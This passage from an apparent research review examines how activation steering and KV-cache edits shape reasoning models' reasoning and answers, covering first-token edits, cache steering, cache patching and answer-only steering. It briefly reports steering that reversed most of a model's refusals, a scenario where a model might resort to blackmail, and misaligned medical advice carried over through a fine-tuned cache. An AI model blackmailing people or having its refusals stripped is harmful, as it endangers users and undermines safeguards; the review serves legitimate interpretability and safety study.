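The gains were also much smaller in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from outside the DeepSeek-R1 family. With a separate vector for each position, the share of safe StrongREJECT outputs changed by +5.86 points at t0, +4.40 at t1, +2.20 at t2, +2.93 at t3 and −4.76 at t4. Without steering, 77% to 82% of outputs were already safe, which left less room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested each position with one random seed and generated a new unsteered comparison for each. Those comparisons differed by up to 5 points even though the model had not changed, and most of the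 reported gains are no larger than that.

Zhu and Zhu provide evidence that a short run of early edits can also remain effective on tasks about the format of the final answer, which the model writes only after it has finished reasoning. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, this work doesn't separate the effect of a persistent internal state from the effect of the words the model wrote in between.

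### Supplying or banning the first reasoning token

The success of substituting a single word raises the question of how much changing only the text can achieve. Because these edits use no steering vector and the model computes its cache from the altered text as usual, any effect must come from the words.

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) studied why reasoning models rarely follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with one of eight instructions, such as to reason in Spanish, number every sentence or avoid a certain word. They scored each response from 0 to 1 on how well the reasoning followed the instruction, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

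Much of the difficulty lay in the first word. At the start of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89% without an instruction and 99.40% with an instruction that ruled it out. The instructions made suitable openings more likely, but the combined probability of these openings still averaged below 0.25%.

In one version of an experiment, Van Deventer and colleagues wrote the first token of a suitable response into the reasoning and let the model continue. In another, they supplied the first 64 tokens. The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-32B, excluding the supplied text.

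| Instruction | Instruction only | One token supplied | 64 tokens supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in Spanish | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Replace certain letters with digits | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Number each sentence | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Begin each sentence with a marker | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Write in capitals | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| End each sentence with a marker | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
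| Avoid the first person | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Avoid a given word | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

One token was enough when it started a pattern the model could continue, such as a language or a numbered list. It had little effect on how sentences ended, which a first token can't show, or on instructions to leave something out. The results also depended on the model. GLM-5.2, a much larger model with more varied openings, scored 0.77 for numbered sentences without the supplied token and 0.05 when Van Deventer and colleagues supplied it.

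Their other experiment only banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token and let the model choose a different one. Across the eight instructions, the average score rose from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo-3.1-32B. For reasoning in Spanish, it rose from 0.03 to 0.51 and from 0.06 to 0.78, respectively. The ban contains no information about Spanish, so the model must have taken the language from the prompt.

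This resembles what happened with the edited state and the original next word. The instruction was in the cache and available to every reasoning token, but it had little effect when the model kept its usual opening and much more when the opening changed. The experiments show how strongly one early word can affect the form of the reasoning that follows. They don't measure whether the answers changed, so they don't test the last part of the text route, from the reasoning to the answer.

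### Replacing a number in a calculation

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, traced the effect of a text edit through to the final answer. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply numbers by writing out the digits, carries and partial results of long multiplication. After the model had multiplied two four-digit numbers, they replaced one number in its working with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it, and had the model finish the calculation.

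Because each step follows a known procedure, the researchers could work out what answer the model should give if it used the false number. In one example, the model was calculating 8493 × 7, which is 59451. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4, the model wrote 59471 for this step, the result of using the false carry.

The whole calculation matched the prediction in 7,383 of 9,999 cases (74%). The model usually used the replacement, even though the earlier digits still supported the original number.

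Zhu and colleagues call 1,291 of the 2,616 failures shortcuts. These usually occurred where the model was multiplying by 0 or 1. In the step 7967 × 1000, for instance, they changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave the correct result for the step, probably because it copied 7967 from the problem instead of assembling the result from the digits. Another 767 failures were errors in the final addition. In these, the model may have used the false number and then made an unrelated mistake, so the 74% probably understates how often the model used the false number.

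The experiment clearly demonstrates the text route because the altered number determines a specific wrong answer in advance. A response could become safer or change from "yes" to "no" for many reasons, but a model is unlikely to reach a particular wrong product by accident. However, Zhu and colleagues used one small model that they had trained on exactly this kind of working, and long multiplication all but requires the model to use its intermediate results. A model that writes about whether a request is harmful may rely much less on its individual words.

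### Inserting sentences into the reasoning

*Thought Branches* (2025) provides evidence from less rigid reasoning, in a scenario where a model might resort to blackmail. It compares the effects of inserting different sentences into the model's reasoning. These sentences suggest another approach, express doubt, point out an action's consequences, or raise ethical concerns.

Handwritten sentences had small and inconsistent effects on the model's behaviour, as did sentences from another model and sentences the same model had written in a different context. But sentences the model generated at the point of the edit had substantial effects in a consistent direction. The experimenter obtains these by resampling the next sentence until the model produces one of the desired kind.

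Without steering, the model's internal states depend only on the text so far. If an experimenter typed one of the model's own sentences in the same place, the model would compute the same keys and values and continue with the same probabilities. The difference in effect between the model's sentences and handwritten ones must therefore come from the wording and how well it fits the preceding text, not from any intention the model's sentences express. A sentence such as "Let me consider a different approach" may have no effect if the preceding reasoning doesn't suggest one.

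This helps explain why one word had such a large effect in the experiment with "the". The steered model generated that word itself, as a continuation of its own opening, and the word led to refusals much like those the model already gave. An arbitrary word in the same place might have had no effect. So a weak result from an inserted sentence is poor evidence that a model's reasoning doesn't affect its answer, since the sentence may not have fit what the model was already generating.

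## Edits that stay in the model's cache

When Zhang and colleagues left an edited state in the cache but restored the model's usual next word, the edit had no measurable effect on safety. They tested one token and one layer. Other researchers have edited the cached keys and values directly, or replaced the whole cache, and some report large effects.

### How cache steering works

Belitsky and colleagues wanted small instruction-tuned models to reason step by step without an instruction to do so. They start from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same example questions and end with the same new question. In one, the examples include reasoning, which GPT-4o wrote, and in the other they include only the answers. The model processes both, and the experimenters record the keys and values in every layer at the last prompt token, which belongs to the marker that opens the model's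 turn. Averaging the differences over N pairs gives two vectors for each layer l:

Sᴷ = (1/N) Σ (K⁺ − K⁻)

Sⱽ = (1/N) Σ (V⁺ − V⁻)

To steer a new question, they let the model process the prompt and fill its cache as usual. Then they change the entries of one prompt token, once, in every layer:

K* = K + cᴷSᴷ

V* = V + cⱽSⱽ

The model generates its response from this cache with no further edits.

The model computes the scores for its first word from the last prompt token's state, so an edit to that token's cache entries would come too late to change those scores. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The altered entries are then in place before the model picks its first word.

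An edit to the cache doesn't change the residual stream at the edited position, so it can affect the output only when later positions attend to the altered entries. This is true even for the first word of the response. Every token after that can attend to the same entries, which is why one edit can affect a whole response.

Edits to a token's cached entries can compound from layer to layer in the tokens that attend to it. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) explains, for a related method that adds trained entries to the cache, that the changes those tokens pick up in lower layers carry over into higher ones. Belitsky and colleagues argue that they can safely edit all layers at once because the cached entries are fixed, so the edits can't compound, but this is true only of the edited token itself.

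### Longer responses and small gains in accuracy

The clearest effect was on response length. Llama-3.1-8B's responses grew from 156 to 297 tokens, averaged over four benchmarks. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lengthened them only to 175.

Accuracy changed much less. Under greedy decoding, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 1.3 percentage points. The gain was 2.6 points on ARC-Challenge's science questions but only 0.1 on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, where one would expect written steps to help most. With sampling, the steered model was ahead in 14 of the 24 combinations. Gains were larger in the one bigger model tested, Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy on a subset of MATH rose from 66.2% to 73.6%.

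Cache steering also beat a continuous edit in 19 of the 24 combinations under greedy decoding, and it took about 10 milliseconds per token compared with 15. But the two methods differ in too many ways for this to show that editing the cache is better. The continuous edit changed the residual stream at one layer for every generated token. Cache steering changed the keys and values in all layers at one token, with a separate strength for each.

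The results don't isolate the cache route either, because Belitsky and colleagues scored responses that the model wrote freely. The edit's effect must reach the first changed word through the cache, but after that the changed text also affects what the model writes.

One of their smaller experiments suggests that the text route could be important. They built vectors for five styles of reasoning and used them to steer a model with 360 million parameters on 20 questions. Every response steered toward analogies began with "Just like", and every response steered toward stating a strategy up front began with "Strategy:", though half of the latter then repeated the word in a loop. The words "Just like" might be enough to produce an analogy, as "To" was enough to produce most of a steering vector's gain in mathematics. An experimenter could test this by writing "Just like" into an unsteered response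 and letting the model continue.

### Editing the values and leaving the keys alone

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, first tried editing both keys and values, but only 27% of the outputs were still coherent at a strength of 1. This is probably because the models encode a token's position by rotating its key, so subtracting keys from different positions mixes position with content. Pustovit got better results by editing only the values, which the models don't rotate.

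Belitsky and colleagues edited keys without such damage, but their edits were small. Among the strengths they tested, the best multiplier was 0.3 for the keys and about 6 for the values, and accuracy changed little as the key multiplier went from 0 to 0.4. Most of the effect in both methods therefore seems to come from editing the values, which agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found for refusal.

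Pustovit built the vectors from pairs of code examples with the same structure and variable names, but only one example in each pair checked its inputs and handled errors. Adding the difference between the two examples' cached values made models write more careful code. On 15 programming tasks, scored from 0 to 9 by counting signs of careful coding, Qwen3-8B went from 0.60 to 1.93 and Llama-3.1-8B from 1.47 to 2.47. Text in the prompt worked better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80, respectively.

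The effect depended strongly on which layers were edited. Editing only the middle third gave the full gain in Qwen and 80% of it in Llama, while editing only the last third gave almost no gain in Qwen and none in Llama.

Because the models wrote the code freely, these scores also combine the cache and text routes.

### A replay with the text held fixed

One experiment in *VERS* separates the two routes. The method shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models by making them less likely to stop and express doubt about their work. Its steering vector comes from two helper models, one that describes an internal state in words and one that turns a description back into a state. The author took 35 places in one solution where the model was about to write something like "Wait", rewrote the end of each description as a prediction that the solution would continue, and averaged the resulting changes in the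 state. On the full GSM8K test, adding this vector at paragraph breaks cut the token count by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 points.

Each answer receives dozens of edits, and all of them leave altered entries in the cache, so their effects could build up. To check, the author took 789 answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, that the steered 1.7-billion-parameter model had written. The author ran the model over each answer twice, once with the edits and once without, using teacher forcing, in which the model processes a fixed text instead of choosing its own next tokens. The author then compared the probabilities the model gave to every token in the two runs.

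About 1% of the tokens came right after an edit, where the direct route operates. The median token there was 793 times as likely with the edit as without it. The edits could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and for these the median ratio of the probability with the edits to the probability without them was 1.00. The ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of them and exceeded 10 for only 30 tokens out of 1.9 million.

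The first figure is somewhat inflated because the steered model chose those tokens, so they tend to be the ones that steering favoured. But this bias is far too small to explain the contrast, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the edit changes a word and the model continues from the new word.

The test pools all the tokens, so its figures don't show how much the cache affected the final answer. Many tokens in a solution are almost certain given the words before them, so even a substantial change in the cache couldn't alter their probability much. The remaining 0.9% is roughly 17,000 tokens, or about 22 per answer. If a few of those were points where the solution could have gone a different way, small shifts there might matter.

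### Questioning a model after the edit has ended

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, also held the text fixed and found a large effect through the cache. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct processed a fixed opening exchange between a user and the model, they added a vector for a concept, such as death or programming, at layers 21 to 42 of 64. Then they removed the vector, kept the cache and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. They began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

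Because the visible words were the same with and without the injection, any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The injection barely changed the answers to simple factual questions. However, it shifted the answers to some questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points.

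The cache also contained information about which concept the edit had introduced. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick the concept from a list of nine, and used the logit lens to read its choice two layers before the end. With the most favourable prompt, this choice was correct almost every time for "programming" and in 89% of cases for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

It's debatable whether this is introspection, and the role of the explanatory document is unclear. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text of the same length worked better than the explanation, and in Llama-3.3-70B the explanation reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. None of this affects the conclusion about routes, because an edit that had already ended, without changing any words, altered a later answer by 39 points in one context and by 0.1 points in another.

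*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) compares injecting a concept into a model's activations only during the prompt with continuing the injection while the model responds. Models detected the injection about as often in both cases. When the injection was in the middle or later layers, however, they named the concept much less often if the injection stopped at the end of the prompt. At earlier layers, the difference was not significant.

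A plausible explanation is that a late edit to the prompt alters few layers of the cache, while a continuous edit can also raise the score of the concept's name directly.

### Copying whole states from another run

An experimenter can also copy internal states from one run into another, a method called activation patching. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied entire caches between an original model and a fine-tuned version of it. They fine-tuned three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 narrow tasks. They then gave both versions the same prompt and had the original model respond using the fine-tuned model's cache. The original model still computed the scores for every word, so the fine-tuning could affect the response only through the cache.

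Response habits mostly transferred. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache, it answered in German or refused harmless requests, as the fine-tuned model did. In the Qwen models, it also wrote out its reasoning when told not to. Harmful tendencies partly transferred. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never gave misaligned answers with its own cache, but gave them 4.8% of the time when the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for both the prompt and the response. Skills such as extracting structured records from text generally did not transfer.

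Loos and Eberle also kept the text fixed while replacing the cache one token at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions for the response came to those of the fine-tuned model. The predictions changed in jumps at a few tokens that had been identical in every training example, such as the markers between turns. For the harmful tendencies, replacing the entry for the last prompt token caused a large jump. This is good evidence that changing the cache at a few positions can strongly affect later predictions even when the text stays the same, though the test measured probabilities, not behaviour.

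A copied cache can carry much more information than a steering vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers and is usually the same for every prompt. The keys and values of a single token have 65,536 numbers across all layers, and those of a 100-token prompt have about 6.5 million. The cache also contains the details of that prompt. Pustovit confirmed this by loading the cache of a passage instead of putting the passage in the prompt, and the model gave the same answer either way on each of 700 questions. A vector averaged over many prompts keeps mainly what those prompts have in common, such as a tendency to reason, and loses most of the names and numbers.

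Patching results are harder to interpret when the copied states may already contain the answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 arithmetic word problems, once with a worked example that led it to reason and once with an example that gave only the answer. They recorded the outputs of attention heads at each token of the reasoning, then copied them into the run without reasoning, at the position where the model gives its answer. This patch acts directly on the scores for the answer and does not edit the cache.

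Copying states from one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but copying them from a selected group of heads together moved the scores toward those of the run with reasoning. The effect was weaker when the states came from a different problem, and random states didn't reproduce it.

A model has often written the result by the end of its reasoning, so the group of heads may have copied the correct number. Copying would explain why states from the same problem worked best, but not why states from other problems also had an effect. The effect of states from other problems suggests that the heads also carry something more general.

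Dura and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on these heads by switching them off. Accuracy with reasoning fell from 65.6% to zero. It fell to 37.5% when they switched off randomly chosen heads, and to 12.5% when they switched off heads selected for their response to random states. Some of the drop may therefore come from choosing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The test used 32 problems, so each one accounts for about 3 percentage points.

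### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that altered the cache. In the second column, "state" means the residual stream.

| Experiment | What was edited | Layers with altered entries | Text fixed? | Effect through the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belitsky and colleagues | Keys and values of one prompt token | All | No | Not separated from the text |
| Pustovit | Cached values | All, or one third at a time | No | Not separated from the text |
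| *VERS* | State at paragraph breaks | Last 7 of 28 | Yes | Very small for most tokens |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | State throughout the opening exchange | About the upper two thirds | Yes | 0.1 to 39 points, depending on the prompt |
| Loos and Eberle | Keys and values up to a chosen token | All | Yes | Large for habits, small for skills |

Fixing the text may well account for some of the apparent effect of cache steering and value steering. It can't be the whole explanation, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues and Loos and Eberle found strong effects with fixed text, as did Berg and Kaiser in their experiment on choices between two places. The other explanations below are untested, because none of these studies changed only one factor in another study's design.

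Depth is a strong candidate explanation. The edits in *VERS* come after three quarters of the layers, so at each paragraph break they change only the cache entries for the last quarter of the layers. Pustovit found that editing values in the last third of the layers had almost no effect on coding style. If the same is true of doubt in mathematical reasoning, an edit at a lower layer would have a stronger effect through the cache.

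The position of the edited token may also matter. Belitsky and colleagues found that cache steering usually worked best at the token that ends the prompt, which they think gathers information from the text before it. Loos and Eberle found their largest jumps at similar tokens. Later tokens may attend less to a paragraph break in the middle of a solution than to the end of the prompt. The methods also differ in how many tokens they edit. *VERS* edits only about 1% of them, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues edited the whole opening exchange.

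The size of the edit is less likely to explain the small effect in *VERS*, because the added vector was as long as the state it was added to. The choice between keys and values is harder to assess, because an edit to the residual stream changes both, in proportions that depend on the model's weights, while cache steering changes each separately.

The experiments also measured different things. The replay in *VERS* covered almost every token of long mathematical solutions, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked at one word in reply to a question about the edit. An altered cache entry could have no effect on hundreds of tokens and then affect the one token that attends to it. Repeating the *VERS* replay and comparing only the probabilities of the final answers would show whether that happens in mathematical reasoning.

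## Steering the answer separately from the reasoning

An edit that starts after the reasoning block has ended can't change the block's words or their cached keys and values. If the answer changes, the edit must have either altered how the model uses its finished reasoning or pushed the model directly toward different words.

### How attention from the answer to the reasoning is measured

*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what three reasoning models attend to while they write their answers. This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who steered tool calls. The models were R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. After reasoning, these models write a short worked solution that ends with the result, so the "answer" here is several sentences long.

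For each answer token i, Chen and colleagues take the attention weights on the T reasoning tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. They then compute the average position, which they call the attention centroid:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · (j/T)

Here aᵢⱼ is the rescaled weight on reasoning token j. The centroid is near 0 when an answer token attends to the start of the reasoning and 1 when it attends only to the last token. If an answer token splits its attention equally between the 20th and 60th of 100 reasoning tokens, its centroid is 0.4, even though it gives the 40th no weight. Because the weights are rescaled, the centroid also doesn't show how much attention the reasoning receives in total, compared with the question and the answer so far.

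In correct solutions to GSM8K word problems, the centroid usually moved forward through the reasoning as the answer progressed. Attention also returned repeatedly to a few passages, such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. In most incorrect solutions, attention was scattered.

Three people looked for this pattern in 200 randomly chosen solutions from the Llama model. They disagreed on three solutions. Among the rest, they found the pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones. In a second set, they found it in 48 of 50 correct solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones.

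Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of internal certainty. A simpler explanation is that the answer restates the reasoning in order, so each sentence attends to the passage it restates. Reasoning full of abandoned attempts is harder to restate in order and more likely to be wrong. Reasoning with few abandoned attempts could therefore produce both the orderly attention and the correct answer, without one causing the other.

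*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) also found that answer tokens in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models consistently attend to the reasoning, and that small changes to the model's states during the reasoning can flip the answer. So the answer depends on the reasoning, but these findings don't show that a forward-moving centroid makes the answer more accurate.

### Building a vector for each segment

To turn the pattern into a steering method, Chen and colleagues score each solution by how its answer attends to the reasoning. Half of the score is geometric and measures how steadily the centroid moves forward. The other half is semantic and measures whether attention falls on useful steps or on mistakes, as labeled by other language models.

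They collect 875 correct and 875 incorrect solutions, then discard the lowest-scoring fifth of the correct ones and the highest-scoring fifth of the incorrect ones, leaving 700 of each. They average the model's states over the reasoning tokens and, separately, over the answer tokens. For each segment, the steering vector is the average for correct solutions minus the average for incorrect ones. They add the reasoning vector while the model reasons and the answer vector while it answers.

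For comparison, the ordinary method takes 700 randomly chosen solutions of each kind, averages over all their tokens together, and adds the resulting vector throughout. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and model | No steering | Ordinary vector | Filtered samples, two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| GSM8K, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.8 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
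| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 91.9 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| MATH500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.6 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| MATH500, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.6 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| MATH500, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.8 |

The gains over ordinary steering are small, at three to five problems out of 500 on MATH500. Because the models sample their words, a rerun could easily shift a score by that much. The consistency of the gains is more convincing than their size. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of computing the vectors on three models and three benchmarks, and the new method scored higher in all 27 comparisons.

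Steering with vectors that separate correct from incorrect reasoning doesn't always help. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested several kinds of vector on 512 arithmetic problems and found no consistent improvement. Steering at more points changed more outcomes, mainly for the worse.

### Better samples or a better edit site

Unlike ordinary steering, the new method filters the solutions and uses separate vectors. Either change could explain the gains.

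Chen and colleagues tested whether the larger initial pool of solutions was responsible. They filtered the same 700 correct and 700 incorrect solutions that ordinary steering uses, which left 560 of each. The result matched or slightly beat ordinary steering, so the method doesn't need a larger pool. But if the test also used separate vectors, as the main method does, it doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

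Another test removed one half of the score at a time. For the Llama model on GSM8K, accuracy was 88.1% with the full score, 87.6% without the semantic half and 87.3% without the geometric half, so some of the gain may come from how the solutions are chosen. Both reduced versions are still more accurate than ordinary steering, at 86.7%, but each still filters solutions by the remaining half of the score, so we can't credit the difference to the separate vectors.

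The missing comparison is a run with separate vectors computed from unfiltered solutions. If that run scored about 86.7%, the whole improvement would come from the choice of samples and none from the edit site.

### Steering only the answer

Chen and colleagues also tried steering the answer but not the reasoning. The Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.8% to 86.6%, about the same as with ordinary steering of the whole response. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so this is a net gain of about 11 correct answers.

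An answer-only edit can help most when the reasoning is right and the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues give an example in which Grady has 20 red and 15 blue cubes and gives Gage two fifths of the red ones and a third of the blue ones. Gage "had" 10 red and 12 blue cubes, and the question is how many he has now. In its reasoning, the model goes back and forth between 22 and 35 before settling on 35, the correct total. But in its answer, it treats the 10 and 12 cubes as what Gage has after the gift, and gets the problem wrong.

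Chen and colleagues inspected the solutions by hand and found that such mismatches were rare. An answer-only edit could therefore improve accuracy only slightly, which makes it more plausible that the results on some of the 11 questions were due to chance.

They attribute the gain to better use of the evidence in the reasoning. However, the vector is a difference between correct and incorrect solutions, and its construction doesn't force it to act through attention. It could instead help the model avoid arithmetic slips while writing out the solution. They report that the full method raised the model's average confidence from 82.8% to 84.1%, but a more confident model doesn't necessarily attend to its reasoning differently. A more direct test would change the attention itself, as *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* does in one of its comparisons by multiplying the attention weights on a single reasoning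 step by 100 or by 0.

An edit applied only to the answer is active throughout the worked solution, not just at the final number. It can therefore change an early sentence, and the model can then calculate a different result from it. All three routes are available within the answer.

### Steering only the reasoning

The full method gained 2.3 points on the same test, and the answer-only edit gained 0.8. The other 1.5 points may not all come from the reasoning vector, because the two edits may interact and Chen and colleagues didn't run the reasoning vector alone. The reasoning vector clearly changed the text, since the word "wait" appeared 7.63 times per solution instead of 9.40.

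*Sparks of Rationality* includes a condition that edits only the reasoning tokens. In several tasks, steering just those tokens toward an emotion had broadly similar effects to steering every token, which suggests that editing the answer as well added little in those tasks. The study also found that emotional steering made little difference to many decisions when the model didn't reason first.

The timing of an edit within the reasoning matters too. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) divides the reasoning into phases and learns a steering direction for each. Steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in all phases raised its GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 84.6%, correcting 38.7% of the wrong answers and making 3.3% of the right ones wrong. Steering in only the first or second phase often worked better than steering in only a later one, although later states better predicted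 whether the answer would be correct. Zhang and colleagues found the same mismatch between reading and steering in the opening words of the reasoning.

*Beyond a Single Direction* reports that steering R1-Distill-Llama-8B reversed 39% of its refusals when the reasoning text stayed fixed and 94% when the model rewrote its reasoning under steering.

### When steering after the reasoning has the opposite effect

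A small study on the forum LessWrong, *Analysing CoT alignment in thinking LLMs with low-dimensional steering*, used separate vectors for the start of the reasoning and the start of the answer to try to control how closely the answer follows from the reasoning.

The author first fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B on mathematics problems for which GPT-4 had written useless reasoning followed by a correct answer. The fine-tuned model wrote irrelevant reasoning but kept almost all of its accuracy, which suggests that it didn't need reasoning for most of these questions. The author then computed two vectors by subtracting the original model's average states from the fine-tuned model's, one for tokens at the start of the reasoning and one for tokens just after it. Both vectors should point toward the fine-tuned behaviour, so subtracting them should undo it.

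Subtracting the vector at the start of the reasoning made the reasoning much more coherent, and at a strength of about 1.0 it removed the fine-tuned behaviour altogether.

Subtracting the vector after the reasoning made the answer worse. The answer was less of an attempt to solve the problem and continued in the style of the model's useless reasoning. Adding the vector produced more of an attempt, but the answer still wasn't coherent.

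The author hypothesizes that subtracting the vector makes the answer depend more on the reasoning, so useless reasoning makes the answer worse. The fine-tuning makes this less surprising, because the model had to learn to disregard irrelevant reasoning and return to the question to answer correctly. The vector computed after the reasoning probably captures some of this habit, so subtracting it makes the model continue from whatever it has just written.

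The evidence is thin. The author ran the experiments in a couple of days, reports not having much experience in interpretability research, and thinks some of the claims may need more exhaustive tests. The steered answers were sometimes ungrammatical or kept repeating a token. The model may also have overfitted to its training data, in which case any strong vector might disrupt its answers, but random vectors and vectors from other layers had much less effect or none. The steering vectors also did little to the original model, so they may only work on a model that has already learned the behaviour.

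### Whether an answer vector follows the meaning or the letter

Steering at the answer can fail in a subtler way when the answer is a letter. Suppose option C means "expected" in every example used to compute a vector. The vector may represent the idea that something is expected, or it may only make the model more likely to write "C". A test that keeps the same letters would give the same result in either case.

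Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated them by keeping the vector fixed and changing the labels. Their main dataset, NormBank, classifies behaviours in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which answered without writing any reasoning.

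Gao and colleagues always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected when computing the vectors. For each vector, they averaged the model's state at the last prompt token before answers of one kind and subtracted the average before answers of another. They then added the vector once, at the last token of new prompts, about three quarters of the way through the model's layers. The next token is the answer, so the edit can affect a one-letter answer only by the direct route.

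In one of their examples, the vector steers from "taboo" toward "expected", but the options now look like this:

| Row | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | normal |
| 2 | X | expected |
| 3 | Y | taboo |

If the vector follows meaning, it should favour X. If it follows the answer's index (its place in the sequence of labels), it should favour Z, which is third in X, Y, Z as C is third in A, B, C. If it follows position on the page, it should favour Y, which is now in the third row.

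The simplest version of the test kept the letters A, B and C and changed only their meanings. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering still pushed the model toward the same letters as before. The log-probability of the old target letter rose by 3.00 relative to that of the old starting letter, which multiplies the odds between them by about 20. Measured by meaning, the shift was −0.33, slightly away from the target. These figures average over the three pairs of labels and subtract the effect of random vectors of the same length.

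Across the five ways of reassigning the letters, the effect by index ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the effect by meaning from −0.97 to 2.18. The 2.18 overstates how well the vector follows meaning, because it comes from the version in which A still meant taboo. In that version, a vector that only pushes away from A also pushes away from taboo.

Gao and colleagues then combined six ways of assigning meanings to the labels, three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders to make 108 versions of each question. The table shows the average change in log-probability in favour of the target for each definition of the target.

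| Model | By meaning | By index | By row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The index mattered most in every model except Qwen, where meaning mattered most. The pattern persisted on questions that the models answered correctly under all six assignments of A, B and C, so poor performance on the task doesn't explain it.

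The vector does something less abstract than "index" may suggest. Much of its effect seems to be a preference for the original letters, part of which carries over to similar labels. In Mistral, the effect by index fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. A vector that encoded "the third option" should have worked about equally well with all three sets of labels. Gao and colleagues likewise caution that their result isn't evidence of an abstract index inside the model.

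### The small component that moves the letters

To find out which part of the vector favours the letters, Gao and colleagues measured how the gap between two letters' scores responds to small changes in the model's state. The gradient g gives the direction in which that gap grows fastest. They computed such gradients for many prompts and found that 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, captured more than 90% of their squared length. They then split the steering vector into a part inside this small subspace and a part at right angles to it:

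v = v∥ + v⊥, so ‖v‖² = ‖v∥‖² + ‖v⊥‖²

On average, v∥ had 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but adding it alone kept 96.3% of the effect by index. Adding only the rest of the vector, which had 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0%.

The 96.3% is not very surprising. For a small edit, the change in the gap between two letters is roughly αg·v, and g lies almost entirely inside the subspace, so v⊥ could hardly have changed that gap, whatever it contained. The 15.4% is more informative, because a random vector in a space of several thousand dimensions would have less than 1% of its squared length in 16 of them. The difference between averages was meant to capture a social judgment, but it has far more of its squared length in the subspace that affects the letters' scores than chance would explain.

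The full vector shifted the answer toward the right meaning by 0.018 in probability. Removing v∥ left v⊥, which shifted it by only 0.006, so the removal did not isolate a vector that steered the answer by meaning.

Gao and colleagues also computed a vector at the end of the scenario, before the question and options appeared. Its effect by index was 98.3% smaller, but its effect by meaning was also smaller, so avoiding the option letters was not enough to produce a useful vector.

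### Where meaning wins

The preference for letters developed with depth. At half depth, with vectors of equal length, steering followed meaning slightly more than index. By three-quarters depth, it clearly followed index more than meaning in the A/B/C test.

The result reversed on Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges whether an action is bad, ok or good. On average across the four models, steering followed meaning more than index under all five reassignments of the letters. Depth may help explain the reversal, since Gao and colleagues steered Llama and Mistral at layer 16 of 32 in this test and at layer 23 on NormBank. But the examples, prompts and steering strength also differed, so the reversal can't be attributed to depth alone.

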